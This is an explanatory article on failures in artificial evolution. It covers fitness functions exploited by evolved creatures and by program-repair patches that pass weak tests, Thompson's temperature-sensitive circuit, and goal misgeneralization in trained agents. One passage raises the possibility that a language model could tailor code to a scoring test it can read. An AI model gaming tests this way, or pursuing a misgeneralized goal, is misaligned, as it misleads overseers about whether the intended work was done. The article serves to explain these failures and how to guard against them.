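# Exploited fitness functions and evolved inner goals: two failures in artificial evolution

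## Artificial evolution and the two failures in brief

Artificial evolution is the deliberate use of replication, variation and selection to produce designs, programs or behaviours, usually inside a computer. Engineers use it to search for solutions they could not easily work out by hand, and biologists use it to watch evolution in a setting they control. The results often surprise the people who set up the run. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 such surprises, most of which researchers had until then passed on by word of mouth.

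Some of these stories have since become warnings about artificial minds, and they illustrate two different failures. In fitness exploitation, a candidate scores high on the experimenter's measure under the test conditions without doing what the experimenter wanted. In the other, rarer failure, the evolved agent has an inner goal, its own standard for selecting or learning its actions, which stops matching the measure when conditions change.

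### The evolutionary loop

A run starts with a population of candidates, usually random. Each has a genotype, a string of symbols that works like a much simplified DNA, and a phenotype, the body, program or behaviour that the string encodes. For a legged robot, the genotype might be a list of numbers that set the controller, and the phenotype might be the resulting gait. The fitness function scores each candidate, and the scores determine which ones reproduce. For the robot, an obvious choice is the distance it walks before falling.

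*Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2021) gives an example small enough to do by hand. The fitness function counts the ones in a string, so 111 would be perfect. The three members of the population, 010, 101 and 000, score 1, 2 and 0.

Selection comes next. A common method works like a roulette wheel on which better candidates have wider slots. One way to set the widths is to compute 1/(1 + shortfall) for each candidate, where the shortfall is how far it falls below the maximum score, and divide each result by the total. Here the shortfalls are 2, 1 and 3, which give 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4, so the three candidates have chances of about 31%, 46% and 23% at each draw. Even the worst one can become a parent. Experimenters usually want this, because a population that settles too early on its current best stops exploring.

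Suppose the draw picks 010 and 101. Crossover cuts both strings at the same random point and swaps the tails. If the cut falls after the first symbol, the children are 001 and 110. Mutation then occasionally flips a symbol at random. If it flips the last symbol of 110, the result is 111, which has a perfect score that neither parent had. The children make up the next generation, and the computer repeats the scoring, selection, crossover and mutation, typically for a preset number of generations.

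The experimenter chooses the encoding, the simulated world and the scoring rule. After that, a candidate's chance of having offspring depends only on its score, not on what the experimenter wants or how the candidate works inside. Two candidates with equal scores have the same chance, even if one does the job properly and the other relies on a quirk of the test.

### Explicit scores and open-ended worlds

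Not every run has a fitness function. Lehman and colleagues compare runs that do to horse breeding, where a person decides which animals to mate to get faster or smaller ones. The fitness function automates the breeder's decision. Most engineering work uses one because it starts from a result that somebody wants.

The alternative resembles natural selection. The experimenter fills a simulated world with digital organisms, programs that copy themselves, and lets them compete for limited resources such as processor time or storage space. Some last long enough to replicate and others disappear. "Fitness" here just means success at leaving copies, since the experimenter sets no target and computes no score. Researchers mostly build such worlds to study evolution itself.

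An open-ended world has no scoring rule for the experimenter to get wrong, so fitness exploitation in the strict sense can arise there only if the experimenter adds a test or filter. An organism in such a world could still have an inner goal, which one would compare with replication.

### Three meanings of "goal"

When people say that an evolved system had "the wrong goal", they may be talking about the intended task (what the experimenter wanted done), what the fitness function rewards, or what the evolved agent itself pursues, if it pursues anything.

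That "if" is needed because plenty of well-adapted things pursue nothing. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap. A designer searched through possible shapes and chose one that keeps water in the bottle, but the cap searches for nothing. The paper calls what a system is optimized to do its "purpose" and what it optimizes for, if anything, its "goal", so a bottle cap has a purpose but no goal.

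Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, draw nearly the same distinctions for trained AI systems, between the ideal objective (what the designers want), the design objective (the scoring rule actually used) and the revealed objective (the one that best describes what the system does). The revealed objective is a looser notion than an inner goal. Shah and colleagues infer it from behaviour and state that it requires no internal representation of a goal. An agent has an inner goal only if something inside it, such as an inherited neural network that rates how good a situation is, steers what it does or learns.

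Each of the two failures is a mismatch between adjacent items in this list. Fitness exploitation is a mismatch between the intended task and the fitness function. It does not depend on the agent's own aims, and the agent need not have any. For example, Karl Sims evolved block creatures for speed, and they scored well by growing tall and toppling over. The scoring rule fully explains that result. Lehman and colleagues think this kind of mismatch, between what experimenters meant to select and what they did select, is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners.

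The other failure is a gap between the fitness function and the inner goal. It can occur only in an agent that has an inner goal, which is probably one reason clear cases are scarce. Lehman and colleagues sort their anecdotes under four headings, none of which concerns what an evolved creature pursues. AI researchers later described two very similar gaps and called closing them outer and inner alignment.

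### A breeder's measure and a mayfly's taste

Poultry farming offers a familiar case of a poor measure. A breeder who wants a flock that lays many eggs breeds from the hens with the highest individual counts. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* (Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues, 2023) explains that the most productive hens in a coop are also the nastiest, and that they peck and cannibalize their neighbours. Breeding from them spreads the aggression. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) reports that in earlier experiments with chickens, the individually selected birds laid fewer eggs over the year, pecked one another's feathers heavily and died more often. The individual egg counts, even if perfectly accurate, did not measure how productive the hens would be as a flock, which was what the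 breeder wanted.

A better measure fixed the problem. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, housed hens with the same father together in one cage and kept or rejected each family as a unit. Annual mortality in this line fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, close to the 9.1% among unselected hens caged alone. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year. Because the 68% comes from the group-selected line itself, the fall shows the effect of the new measure rather than the damage done by the old one.

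Nature has better examples of a taste that is no longer useful than the farm does, but they involve only two of the three "goals". Natural selection has no experimenter and therefore no intended task, which leaves reproductive success and whatever guides the animal's behavior.

Females of the mayfly *Ephoron virgo* lay their eggs on rivers. Mayflies recognize water by horizontally polarized light, whose waves vibrate mostly in the horizontal plane, as they do when light reflects off smooth water. In *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo*, Szaz, Horvath and colleagues (2015) observed a bridge over the Danube where street lamps drew the females up from the river and the asphalt under the lamps reflected light with the same polarization. The females still flew and laid eggs as well as ever, but the cue they used to find water now led them to lay on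 the road, where the eggs do not hatch. In tests above the river, a horizontally polarized light attracted on average five to ten times as many mayflies as an unpolarized one.

A mayfly's attraction to polarized light may be little more than a reflex, so human appetite is a stronger example of a goal. *The evolution of personality disorders*, a review of evolutionary ideas in psychiatry, mentions the craving for fat and carbohydrates that once drove people to look for game and fruit and now leads them to fast food and pastries. People make plans and spend money to satisfy that craving, so it serves as a standard for choosing among actions.

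### Off-distribution conditions

Neither the asphalt road nor the pastry shop existed while selection shaped the taste in question. Conditions are called off-distribution when they differ from those in which the candidates evolved or trained, as a slope does for a creature that evolved on flat ground. The "distribution" is the range of situations that the process sampled, including features that nobody thought of as a choice, such as the lighting or the length of a trial.

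New conditions often just break the solution rather than expose an inner goal. This is called a capability failure, in which the system loses its competence and no longer achieves anything in particular. The best-known case in this literature is the circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved.

Shah and colleagues show the contrast in a single agent. Through reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty), it had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated world full of obstacles, often alongside a partner bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot. When they instead replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered around the obstacles as skilfully as before, but it followed its partner into repeated penalties and did much worse than an agent acting at random.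 Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent outside its training distribution but pursues something other than the intended task, even though the training signal was correct. The agent acts as if it had an inner goal such as "follow the partner", but its behaviour alone does not establish that it has one.

The three failures therefore look different depending on where one observes them.

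| Failure | Under the test conditions | Off-distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitness exploitation | High score, intended task not done | No need to look: the failure is already visible |
| Inner goal that parts from the fitness function | High score, and often the intended task done too | Competent behaviour that serves the inner goal at the expense of the score |
| Capability failure | High score, intended task done | Competence lost |

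### Why a better measure repairs only one gap

Muir's hens improved because he changed what he measured. Changing the measure does not fix a gap between the measure and an inner goal, as a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues shows. An agent trains in mazes where every door is red, and it scores 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same score in every one of these mazes, so the scores do not favor either. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the two agents head for different things. Rewording the scoring rule could not have prevented this, because the rule already rewarded exactly what the designers wanted.

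Shah and colleagues ran an experiment with the same structure. Their agent moved around a grid, gaining a point for each apple it collected and losing one each time a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed a monster on contact. One version of the agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. When tested on episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and missed apples as a result. Another version trained on episodes of 100 steps, long enough to include periods without monsters, and behaved almost identically to one trained on the full 200. Only the range of situations changed under a constant scoring rule. The researchers designed the grid to produce this effect, so the experiment shows that it can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

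Fixing the measure may therefore leave a system's other fault in place. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise argues that an AI system can learn the wrong goal even when the intended goal is perfectly specified, and that an imperfect specification and a wrongly learned goal can also occur together.

Correcting the rule and correcting the trials require different knowledge. One could object that they are the same kind of repair, since a score taken over more varied trials is a better measure, and in practice an experimenter does revise both together. But to correct the rule, the experimenter has to work out what he really wants. To correct the trials, he has to guess which of the features that stayed constant during the run will later change, and Shah and colleagues consider it a core difficulty that nobody can anticipate all of them. The mayflies had no asphalt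 to evolve on, so Szaz and colleagues propose changing the design of bridges and their lighting.

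## Exploiting the fitness function: Sims's creatures and programs that passed faulty tests

Let F(x) be the score the fitness function gives a candidate x, and let V(x) be how well x does the intended task, both under the test conditions. A candidate exploits the fitness function when the search arrives at it because F(x) is high, although V(x) is low. The computer calculates only F during the run. The experimenter judges V, usually afterwards, by watching a video or reading the winning program.

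The definition mentions the search because selection amplifies a test's errors. A test that scores a few random candidates too high is only inaccurate, but under selection those candidates leave more offspring, which inherit the traits that produced the false scores. After some generations, the run has mainly produced candidates that exploit the error.

A candidate can exploit a fitness function without having a goal, and some of the clearest cases are objects that could not have one. Lehman and colleagues describe a lens system, evolved by Christian Gagné's group, that outperformed by a factor of two the designs another optimization method had identified as probably the best. It met every formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. William Punch evolved arrangements of carbon atoms for a group of physicists, who hoped to find a new low-energy molecule and supplied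 their own model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The run produced very low energies by putting all the atoms at the same point in space.

A strange result isn't always an exploit. Antoine Cully's team evolved gaits for a simulated six-legged robot, looking for the fastest gait at every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground the whole time, but the run produced a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The team wanted as many different gaits as possible so that a damaged robot would have alternatives, and this gait served that goal. Babak Hodjat's group evolved a solution to a signal-routing problem that used fewer rules than the problem seemed to need, so they suspected a bug in the scoring. They checked the solution on every possible case and found it correct. It relied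 on the order in which the software evaluated its rules.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once there is pressure to raise it. Lehman and colleagues compare misspecified fitness functions to metrics corrupted in this way in human society. Simple algebra shows why the comparison holds.

Suppose F and V are in the same units, and define E(x) = F(x) − V(x), the part of the score that the candidate did not earn. In a random starting population, V may account for most of the differences in F, and the fitness function then ranks the candidates quite well. Selection raises F through whichever part is easier to raise. If mutations that add a point to E are more common than mutations that add a point to V, the population will climb mostly through E, and the good ranking at the start is little evidence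 about the winners at the end. Lehman and colleagues observe that a loophole is often simpler to evolve than the intended behavior.

People in an office or a school know about the target and adjust their behaviour to it. The law also applies to an evolutionary run, even though the candidates need not know anything. Higher-scoring candidates are copied more often, which has the same effect as deliberate gaming.

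### Sims's falling towers

Karl Sims published his evolved creatures in 1994. Each was a set of rectangular blocks connected by joints, with a small network that turned signals from its sensors into forces at the joints. The genotype specified both the body and the network, so the two evolved together. A typical population had 300 creatures. The best fifth survived each generation, and a run lasted 50 to 100 generations.

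For movement on land, the score was a creature's average ground velocity over its lifetime of ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. A tall body holds potential energy, which turns into speed as the body topples, and some creatures added a somersault that kept them moving forward for longer. In the terms used above, height was an easy source of E, because each creature began the trial in the pose its genes gave it and did no work to stand up. Height was also easier to evolve than walking, since one mutated number can lengthen a block, while walking needs several joints to push in the right order.

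Sims kept the velocity measure but changed the start of the trial. He first ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had sunk to a stable minimum, and only then began scoring, so a tower had already fallen by that time. His fix shows that the term "fitness function" has to cover the starting pose, the length of the trial and everything else that affects the score, as well as the formula.

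His swimming score had similar precautions. It used the greatest distance from the starting point, so creatures that swam in circles scored low. It also gave extra weight to speed late in the trial, so creatures that relied on one good push at the beginning scored low too.

Sims also ran contests in which two creatures competed for a cube, and he took even more care over height in these. The bodies settled first, as before, and each creature then started behind a plane that slanted up and away from the cube, so taller creatures had to start further back. Some creatures still reached the cube by stretching out a limb and falling forward onto it. Calling this a fair way of grabbing the cube seems at least as reasonable as calling it a leftover of the old exploit, because Sims had asked only for control of the cube.

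### A wrong measure and a faulty simulator

The falling towers obeyed the laws of physics, but some of Sims's other creatures exploited errors in his simulator. The simulator first used the Euler method, which advances time in small steps and treats the velocity as constant within each step. The resulting errors are negligible for slow motion but accumulate for fast motion. On an ideal spring, the simplest form of the method multiplies the energy at every step by 1 + (ωΔt)², where ω is the rate of oscillation and Δt the length of the step, so an oscillation ten times as fast gains a hundred times as much false energy per step. Lehman and colleagues report that Sims's swimmers gained energy in a similar way, by twitching small body parts very quickly, and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. The version that Sims published used a more accurate method, which estimates its own error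 and adjusts the length of the step to suit.

His jumping creatures exploited a different bug. If a creature knocked two corners of its body together in a certain way, the collision code threw it into the air.

One can tell a wrong measure from a faulty simulator by asking what would happen if somebody built the creature. A real tower would also fall over at about the speed the simulator gave it, so the simulator was right and average velocity was a poor definition of walking. A real twitching swimmer would not travel at anything like its simulated speed, so the simulator was wrong, although speed is a good measure of swimming. We can write the fitness function as F(x) = m(s(x)), where the simulator s turns a design into a motion and the measure m turns that motion into a number. An error in either function can make F differ from V, and the repair depends on which one is at fault, because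 changing m does not fix a bug in s.

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the pressure on a cable that stops planes landing on a carrier, and the software exploited a fault in the simulator. Part of the score was low mechanical stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long run, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force so large that the number no longer fitted in memory and rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle landing.

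Nick Cheney's soft robots went further by evolving bodies that changed their simulator's time step. To save computing time, the software used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Some robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the steps became so long that their undersides sank into the ground before the software detected the contact. It then pushed them out again, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift. Cheney's team had to raise the minimum body size, increase the damping on contact with the ground and change how the software chose its time step.

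A twitching swimmer would fail in real water, but it does not belong with the capability failures, which work under their test conditions and fail outside them. Its problem was already visible in the simulation. Free energy was carrying it during the test, and Sims would not have accepted that as swimming. Adrian Thompson's circuit, by contrast, did its job in the laboratory where it evolved.

The measure and the simulator are not always separate. In Punch's carbon project, the physicists' model was both. Video games raise another difficulty because the game program doesn't simulate anything outside itself. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the Atari game Q\*bert that completed the first level in a particular sequence. The game then failed to move on to the next level, and the player collected points almost without limit. It scored nearly a million, compared with a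 previous best of around 24,000. V is high if the researchers wanted points and low if they wanted the game played as its designers meant it. We can't tell from the game's code which they wanted, though most readers will assume the latter.

### Krčah's jumpers under three measures

Peter Krčah worked on the same kind of problem with his own system. *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) describes an algorithm that evolves robots' bodies together with the neural networks that control them. Lehman and colleagues report what happened when he tried to breed creatures that jump as high as possible.

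He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. Most of the results were what he wanted, creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally a run produced a tall tower that scored well without moving.

For a body that rises straight up, F in the equation F = V + E is the greatest height its centre of gravity reaches, V is the height of the jump, and E is the height at which the centre of gravity rests. If the 15 cm jumper's weight is evenly distributed, its centre of gravity rests at 7.5 cm and peaks at about 14.5 cm. An evenly built tower 29 cm tall gets the same score standing still, and any taller one beats it. The measure would have ranked jumping ability correctly among creatures of equal height, but it failed because height could evolve too.

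Krčah fixed this by marking the block closest to the ground at the start and scoring the greatest height that block reached, so a motionless tower scored nothing. The new runs produced some extremely tall creatures with scores almost ten times better, which looked like a great success. When Krčah watched them, he saw a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of its pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up as the body turned over. If the tenfold gain is relative to the 7 cm jumps, the foot reached about 70 cm, which a creature of roughly that height can do just by turning upside down.

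A third measure would have prevented both exploits. It records the height of the creature's lowest block at each moment and uses the largest value during the test as the score. This roughly measures whether the entire creature has left the ground, and Sims scored his jumpers by the height of their lowest part. The table compares the three measures, using illustrative heights for the tower and the pole creature.

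| Creature | Peak of the centre of gravity | Peak of the block that started lowest | Peak of whichever block is lowest at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jumper, 15 cm tall | about 14.5 cm | about 7 cm | about 7 cm |
| Static tower, 60 cm tall | 30 cm | 0 | 0 |
| Head on a pole, 70 cm tall | most of its height | about 70 cm | close to 0 |

Even the third measure is only as reliable as the simulator. Sims's self-colliding creatures did leave the simulated ground, with every block in the air, so they would have received a full score.

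### Programs that passed the tests

In software repair, the fitness function is often a set of tests that programmers wrote for another purpose. GenProg, for example, evolves patches for faulty programs. Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues report in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* that it works on existing software without a formal specification of what the software should do. It scores each variant of the faulty program by the tests it passes, and stops when a variant passes them all.

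*Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013) lists failures, including one from MIT Lincoln Laboratory's trial of GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was in order. The winning patch made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it had no items out of order. The tests did not check that the output contained the same items as the input, presumably because no human programmer would have submitted such a patch.

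In another experiment, the tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. One variant deleted the file and output nothing, and the comparison counted as a pass. Lehman and colleagues add that the other variants in the population then got perfect scores too. This is an odd case for the definition, because those variants had high scores and low value because of what another candidate did. F(x) is the score in the test as it actually runs, and the deletion had broken the test for every variant.

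Some variants slept forever. The experimenters had put a limit on processor time to stop endless computations, and a sleeping program uses none.

Weimer's list also includes a counterpart to the faulty simulator, in which the fault was in the testing software rather than the tests. Two pieces of that software encoded test results differently, so a crash could register as a pass, and GenProg produced a patch that made the program crash every time. Other items on the list were mishaps. One variant emailed the developers so often that Amazon's cloud service warned them about spam, but unless the emails raised its score, this was damage rather than exploitation.

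GenProg's repair of a web server called nullhttpd is harder to classify. The server had a bug that let attackers in through POST requests, which browsers use to submit forms. GenProg had to fix the bug while still passing five tests of ordinary functions, such as fetching a page. Its patch removed POST requests altogether. Adding a sixth test led to a good repair. The sorting patch gave wrong answers on the test inputs themselves, whereas the server patch behaved correctly on all five tests, closed the hole and broke a function that nobody had tested. This makes it a borderline case, close to solutions that fail outside their test conditions. It still seems fair to call it exploitation, since the task was to repair the server with its functions intact, and anyone who read the patch could see that one was missing.

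Weimer advised that, before trusting a test, programmers check whether it could be passed by an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes. An empty program would pass a test that only checks that the output lacks a certain bad string. He also proposed, as a rule of thumb, that the quality of a repair is the minimum of the quality of the technique and the quality of the tests, which implies that a stronger search does not help once the tests are worse than the technique.

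Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), who were critics of the method, give a better idea of how often this happened than the anecdotes do, because they examined a body of reported results instead of picking out memorable ones. Their paper, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, covered the reported patches of GenProg and two similar systems. Because of experimental error, most of the patches did not produce correct outputs even on the inputs in the tests used to validate them. The overwhelming majority of the accepted patches were incorrect, and each amounted to a single change that deleted functionality.

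GenProg's creators, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, have since conceded in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025) that tests are partial by nature, and that it is always possible to construct a program that passes them without meeting the full, unwritten specification. But they do not accept that every deletion is a failure. In one trial, GenProg's patch for a web server vulnerability also disabled the replacement of single characters in text. When the researchers replayed 12,000 past requests of the relevant kind, the share that came out differently was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Le Goues and colleagues also think that requiring a patch to match a human developer's fix, now a common yardstick, is probably too strict.

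They are right that V depends on use. When no human is available to write a better fix, it may be reasonable to close a dangerous security hole with a deletion that no visitor notices. That defence does not apply to the empty list, which is useless to anyone who wants something sorted.

### When a language model writes the variants

GenProg makes crude mutations by deleting, copying and reordering a program's existing code. Le Goues and colleagues find it more surprising that this works at all than that language models can write code. It works partly because roughly 30% of mutations to source code do no harm. Many newer repair systems use language models to propose changes, but they commonly still use tests to judge them.

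An evolutionary search can use a language model in the same way, in place of blind mutation. If the scoring rule stays the same, the argument from F and V still applies, because it doesn't depend on where the variants come from. Le Goues and colleagues similarly say of program repair that passing tests is only a partial argument for a patch's quality, whether the patch comes from formal reasoning or machine learning.

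A better source of variants could still affect which exploits turn up. GenProg can only rearrange code already in the program, whereas a language model can write new code, so it should produce a wider range of both correct solutions and exploits. It is hard to predict which range will grow faster. Weimer's rule suggests that this depends on the tests, because correct solutions have no advantage over exploits if both already get perfect scores.

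The claim that no goal is needed also applies more narrowly here, to the candidate program but not necessarily to the model that proposed it. A program that returns an empty list has no goal, whoever wrote it. But a model that can read the scoring code might tailor the program to the test, which random mutation cannot do. The program's score doesn't show whether the model did this.

People who read the patches provide an imperfect check on V that the tests don't. Le Goues and colleagues have the impression, from talking with developers in industry, that programmers used to have little patience for false alarms but now tolerate slightly wrong suggestions and fix them. They also cite a 2024 study in which correct suggestions greatly improved people's chances of fixing a bug, while suggestions that only passed the tests reduced those chances by a smaller amount.

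### How Lehman's collection came about

Most of the cases above became well known through one paper. Its organizers sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists and received 90 submissions. They chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection and made the contributors co-authors. The anecdotes come from the work of more than 50 researchers and are grouped under four headings: misspecified fitness functions, unintended debugging (where evolution exposes a bug), results that exceeded the experimenters' expectations, and convergence with biology.

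Most cases of fitness exploitation fall under the first two headings, which also include the networks that learned an alternating pattern of food and the organisms that played dead. The other two headings include many non-exploits, such as the elbow-walking robot and the digital parasites that evolved in a world without a scoring rule, so it would be wrong to cite the paper as 32 cases of a machine exploiting its test.

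The collection also doesn't show how often exploitation happens. Estimating a rate would require the number of runs in which it could have happened, which nobody counted. Researchers chose which stories to send in, the organizers then picked the best, and both choices favoured striking cases. The figure of 32 out of 90 is the share of submitted stories that the organizers accepted. The collection could look the same whether one run in five goes wrong or one in five thousand.

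Lehman and colleagues also point out a bias in the other direction. Papers conventionally report the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one, so failed fitness functions rarely get into print. The group suggests surveying practitioners to measure how often surprise occurs. Yet they conclude that surprise in digital evolution is common rather than rare, based on the diversity and abundance of the stories. That opinion deserves some weight because it comes from dozens of people who have run such experiments for years, but it doesn't follow from the collection.

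The collection is much better evidence of how these failures happen than of how often. One well-documented case is enough to show that selecting for height can produce a tower, and readers can check the reasoning without knowing how many other runs produced jumpers. The accounts are also first-hand, which matters because the stories had previously circulated by word of mouth.

### Does "exploitation" credit evolution with intent?

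People in this field often say that evolution cheats, finds loopholes and outwits its masters. Lehman and colleagues write this way too, although they state that evolution lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity. A critic can fairly object to the word "exploitation". Exploiting a rule ordinarily means understanding its purpose and taking advantage of its wording anyway, and neither a population of block creatures nor the procedure that breeds them understands anything. The word also shifts blame onto the algorithm. When Punch's physicists saw their superimposed atoms, they asked, "Why did your genetic algorithm violate the laws of physics?", and his team replied, "Why did your physics model not catch that edge condition?"

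The complaint is right about the connotations, but the definition does not rely on them. The sleeping programs are a good test because they are usually described as if they were responding deliberately to the limit on processor time. Random changes produced many variants, a few of which happened to sleep. The limit eliminated variants that computed for too long but not the sleepers, which had offspring that also slept. This explanation is complete without intent, and the experimenters would repair the test in the same way.

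The experimenter's intention does remain, because V means success at what the experimenter wanted. Without that intention, a tall block would fall over and nothing would have failed. The critic can therefore make a better objection, that experimenters may decide what they wanted only after they see the results. Sims asked for ground velocity, and his towers did move across the ground. Lehman and colleagues concede something close to this when they say that fitness functions often leave out knowledge that experts hold implicitly, and that absurd results can lead to a more explicit understanding of the problem. For example, when Marc Schoenauer tried to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions, the evolved layouts scored very well on a standard criterion in geology. An expert, who had probably never needed to say that rock does not lie that way, rejected them on sight as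 chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks.

In such cases V was somewhat vague before the run, so the verdict "low V" is partly a discovery about what the experimenter wanted. That weakens borderline verdicts, like the one on the Q\*bert player. It hardly affects the verdicts on the empty list or the overflowing brake, because anyone could have stated those tasks beforehand and would have rejected the results.

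## Solutions that worked only under the test conditions: Thompson's circuit

Adrian Thompson's circuit, the best-known capability failure, worked throughout the test and faltered only when its surroundings changed. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes how he evolved it at the University of Sussex. His measurements show that the circuit was sturdier than popular accounts suggest.

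### A hundred cells and no clock

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of logic cells that a computer can rewire by writing bits to the chip's memory. The bits determine what each cell computes and which signals it passes to its four neighbours. His chip, the Xilinx XC6216, had a 64 × 64 grid of cells, and he used a 10 × 10 corner of it. Each cell took 18 bits, so a genotype was a string of 1,800 bits. No setting of the bits could damage the chip, so he could load random strings and test every candidate on real hardware instead of in a simulator.

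The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Both tones were square waves, which switch between a high and a low voltage. A clock, or a resistor and capacitor, would have made it easy to time the waves, but Thompson supplied neither. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, whereas the waves repeat every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds. The circuit therefore had to distinguish periods about 100,000 times longer than the delay of one cell, which many people thought would be impossible.

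The run began with 50 random strings. In each generation the best string survived unchanged, and the other 49 came from parents chosen by rank, with the top string producing, on average, twice as many offspring as the middle one. Mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string. Each test took about five seconds, so 5,000 generations needed about 14 and a half days of testing, which fits the two to three weeks Thompson reports.

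### The score and the one exploit

A test consisted of ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in a random order that changed every time. During each burst, a device called an integrator added up the output voltage. Thompson then calculated:

fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of iₜ over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (sum of iₜ over the 10 kHz bursts) |

Here iₜ is the integrator's reading at the end of burst t, so each sum measures how high the output stayed during one tone. The constants k₁ = 1/30730.746 and k₂ = 1/30527.973 scale the readings, and the factor of 1/10 divides by the number of bursts. The score is highest when the output is always high for one tone and always low for the other. The absolute value means either tone can be the high one. The best circuits switched during the run from high for 1 kHz to high for 10 kHz.

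The two constants differ by only about 0.7%, but the difference was essential. A circuit that merely copies its input to its output is useless, because its output is high half the time for both tones. Its two sums should cancel out, but the integrator gave slightly different readings for the two frequencies, so with equal constants a copying circuit scored slightly above zero and beat circuits that did nothing. Thompson found that copying then became an inescapable local optimum, a design that no small change could improve, so he chose the constants to make copying score zero.

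The copying circuits are the only real case of fitness exploitation in the paper. They scored low in absolute terms, but selection favoured them, and none of their score came from telling the tones apart. In the equation F = V + E, their entire score was E, and it came from a quirk of the measuring equipment.

Thompson had already abandoned an earlier type of score for a different reason. That score recorded only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 1 from a 0. A circuit that moved its output slightly in the right direction scored no higher, and those experiments failed. With the integrator, small improvements raised the score, so selection could build on them.

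### The circuit did the intended task

The best of the 50 random circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input and scored just above zero because of noise. At generation 220, the best circuit mostly copied its input, despite the calibrated constants, but added a rapid ripple that may have raised its score. At generation 650, the output stayed high for the 1 kHz tone, apart from occasional drops, but still followed the 10 kHz tone. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, though rare spikes remained until around generation 4,100. Thompson saw no change over the next thousand generations and chose the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one.

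That circuit had both high F and high V. It held its output at 0 volts for the 1 kHz tone and 5 volts for the 10 kHz tone, and switched between them with no visible delay. Thompson also tried frequencies that had not appeared in the run, and the output was steady at 5 volts for all those above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for all those below 1.6 kHz.

### Unconnected cells that mattered

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson first traced every path that could carry a signal to the output. This eliminated about half of the circuit. He then wrote a program that picked cells at random and clamped them, fixing their output at 0 or 1. It removed a clamp only if the score dropped. Some cells contributed so little that the program missed their effect, so Thompson checked those himself by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. He ended up with 32 necessary cells.

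Some of the 32 cells had no connected path to the output. Clamping the ones in the top left corner caused only stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping one at the bottom right severely degraded the circuit, even though none of its neighbours used the result of its computation. Two working signals did pass through that cell. Thompson suggested that the unconnected cells might affect the others through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring components.

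Such influences can matter because a logic gate is a group of transistors that strongly amplifies its input. Digital designers give each gate time to settle at fully high or fully low, so they can ignore the voltages in between. Thompson imposed no such rule, so signals could circulate at any voltage and small differences in delay could affect the result. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), attribute the circuit's timing to a subtle analogue property, possibly the unintended capacity of its parts to store charge, which changed the circuit's internal delays according to the frequency of the input.

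### Heat, cold and a different part of the chip

The circuit's timing depended entirely on the behaviour of its components, which varies with temperature. During evolution the chip's case stayed within about 5°C of 31.2°C, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that range of roughly 10°C. Thompson then heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening.

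At the normal temperature, the circuit's output flickered for input frequencies between 1.6 and 4.5 kHz. At 43.0°C the upper edge of this band rose past 10 kHz, so the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. At 23.5°C the lower edge fell below 1 kHz, so the output for the 1 kHz tone rose to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time. The circuit still responded to frequency in both cases.

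*The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) gives the circuit's operating range as ±5°C and calls this small by conventional standards. The population evolved within that same range. The faults begin somewhere between the limits of that range and the two temperatures Thompson reports, so the true operating range may be a little wider.

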